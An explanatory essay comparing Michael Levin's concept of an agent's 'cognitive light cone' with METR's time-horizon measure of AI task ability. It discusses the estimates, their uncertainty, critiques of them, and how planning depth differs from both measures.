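In physics, the light cone of an event contains everything that a signal from that event could reach. In *The Computational Boundary of a “Self”* (2019), the biologist Michael Levin borrowed the term to define an agent's cognitive light cone, the region of space and time containing the events that the agent can measure, model and try to affect. In his diagram, the horizontal axis is distance from the agent and the vertical axis is time, with memory below the present and anticipation above it.

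Pezzulo and Levin describe the cone as the size of the goals a system can represent and pursue. A bacterium's goals concern the sugar concentration around it. A single cell's goals cover a few microns and some minutes of memory and anticipation. A person can store sugar for a cake or work towards stable world food prices in the coming century, long after their own death. Groups of cells can have larger goals than any of their members. If an axolotl (a kind of salamander) loses a limb, its cells rebuild it, although no single cell could represent a whole limb.

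The cognitive light cone seems to depend more on the agent than on its situation. *Biology, Buddhism, and AI* distinguishes it from a physical light cone, which contains the states an agent could reach. When the engineer goes to prison, her physical cone shrinks, but her cognitive cone may hardly change if she spends her sentence designing a bridge for people who haven't been born yet.

Having a large goal is different from being good at reaching it. Levin's definition requires only that the agent try, so someone who campaigns without any effect for world peace in the next century has a larger cone than someone who builds an excellent boat this year. Pezzulo and Levin say only "as a first approximation" that an agent with a larger cone can solve harder problems.

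They also give the cone many dimensions, including the complexity of the goals and the variety of means for reaching them, and these need not increase together. A honey bee can navigate over long distances but has limited reach in time. A squirrel that buries nuts in one small wood for the winter might reach further in time but over less distance. The cone gives no way to decide which animal has the greater reach overall, because nobody has proposed how to weigh distance against time.

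Researchers would also need to find out what an agent's goals are. If they amputate an axolotl's limb, it grows back and stops growing when it is complete, which is good evidence that the cells are working towards a particular shape. A language model's goals are harder to establish, because a user can give it the goal of stabilising food prices for a century by typing one sentence. If that were enough, anyone could enlarge the model's cone just by typing a prompt. A useful test would have to check whether the model keeps working towards the goal when something gets in the way.

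### METR's time horizon

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is how long people typically take to complete the tasks that an AI completes with a 50% success rate. The paper reported a horizon of around 110 minutes for the leading models of the time, such as OpenAI's o3, and found that the horizon of leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

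METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR measures an AI agent's time horizon. METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and takes the geometric mean of their times on successful attempts. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long. AI agents then attempt the same tasks, and METR fits an S-shaped curve that predicts success from task length. Suppose the curve gives an agent a 65% chance of success on one-hour tasks, 50% on two-hour tasks and 35% on four-hour tasks. Its 50% horizon is two hours, and its 80% horizon is about 25 minutes.

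By early 2026 the estimated horizons had become much longer and less certain. METR's estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. One of the original paper's main authors, writing for METR (2026), said he had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview with a horizon of at least 16 hours, and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure longer horizons.

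The speed of the trend depends partly on the choice of tasks. When METR (2026) enlarged its task suite in January and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models, the estimated doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89.

METR's next major update came in November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) concluded in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities relevant to AI R&D were improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities kept improving exponentially, but models were weaker at tasks that require judgement. One task was to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff didn't consider any of the models' designs useful.

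### What an hour of human work measures

When a time horizon is measured in hours of human work, an extra hour doesn't add the same amount of difficulty everywhere on the scale. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AIs without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. He found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

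The human completion times are also uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that including people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%, and that a systematic error as large as the differences between people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. The doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. METR's method therefore seems better for measuring how fast AI is improving than for measuring how capable a particular model is, although the analysis couldn't rule out that stronger people may have attempted the harder tasks, which would bias the results.

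The horizon also depends on the kind of task. A METR author reports that horizons for visual computer use are 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software, and puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. He adds that a horizon of several hours doesn't mean people can hand every shorter task to the model, because some work is worth automating only if the model succeeds at least 98% of the time.

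Evidence from inside companies points to shorter horizons on real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October its agents completed an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success rates also varied by type of work, with 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the commentator Ramez Naam puts the 80% horizon on real tasks at about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates extrapolated from METR's data were 33 and 41 times as long.

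Part of this gap arises because METR measures horizons by how long human testers take, and its testers were new to each task. Naam cites an estimate that a specialist might be up to ten times faster. Even after dividing by ten, the extrapolated horizons would be three or four times too long. Naam adjusted OpenAI's figure himself, and he compared real work with extrapolated horizons, not ones METR measured. His comparison is still a good reason not to treat a benchmark horizon as the length of job an AI can do in an office.

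### Reach and planning depth

Planning depth is how many steps ahead an agent considers before it acts. Neither the light cone nor METR's horizon measures it, because an agent can have a large light cone or a long horizon with very little planning.

A system can pursue a distant goal without planning many steps ahead. An axolotl's cells rebuild a limb over weeks, and they could do this by repeatedly reducing the difference between the present shape and the finished one, much as a simple thermostat heats a room without predicting its temperature. A worker who sets up a monthly pension payment has a goal forty years away but made the whole plan in an afternoon. A chess program may search twenty moves ahead, but its goal lies within a single game. The worker therefore has a much longer horizon than the program by Levin's measure, which depends on how distant a system's goals are, but a shorter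 one by planning depth.

METR describes its horizon as a measure of a task's difficulty. It doesn't measure how long an AI works or how far ahead it looks. METR says AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. One reason is that they can often write a program in a single attempt where a person would go through many versions. An agent may therefore finish a two-hour task without planning, because it already knows the answer.

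METR excludes tasks that are long only because they contain many separate parts. It counts solving a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Its typical long task is more like finding the faults in a complex system, where each repair reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried. This requires memory and persistence, but an agent might still finish by fixing whichever fault it sees next. Hochberg calls dealing with each part of a problem "solving" and choosing a route through the parts "planning", and argues that excellent solving alone can reach some goals.

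The horizon is harder to interpret when it is extrapolated to months or years. METR's author points out that all the tasks in its original suite were self-contained, whereas most projects that take people months involve working with others. If an AI had a three-year horizon, it would be unclear whether it could do three years of a person's job alone or only with regular feedback from a manager.

To measure how far ahead an agent plans, researchers would need to vary how soon a decision's consequences appear while keeping the amount of work the same. They could build pairs of two-hour programming tasks. In the first task of each pair, a bad early decision would cause an error message within a minute. In the second, it would do no visible harm until the last ten minutes, too late to start again. An agent that only reacts to problems as they appear should do much worse on the second task, while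 an agent that plans ahead should do nearly as well on both.
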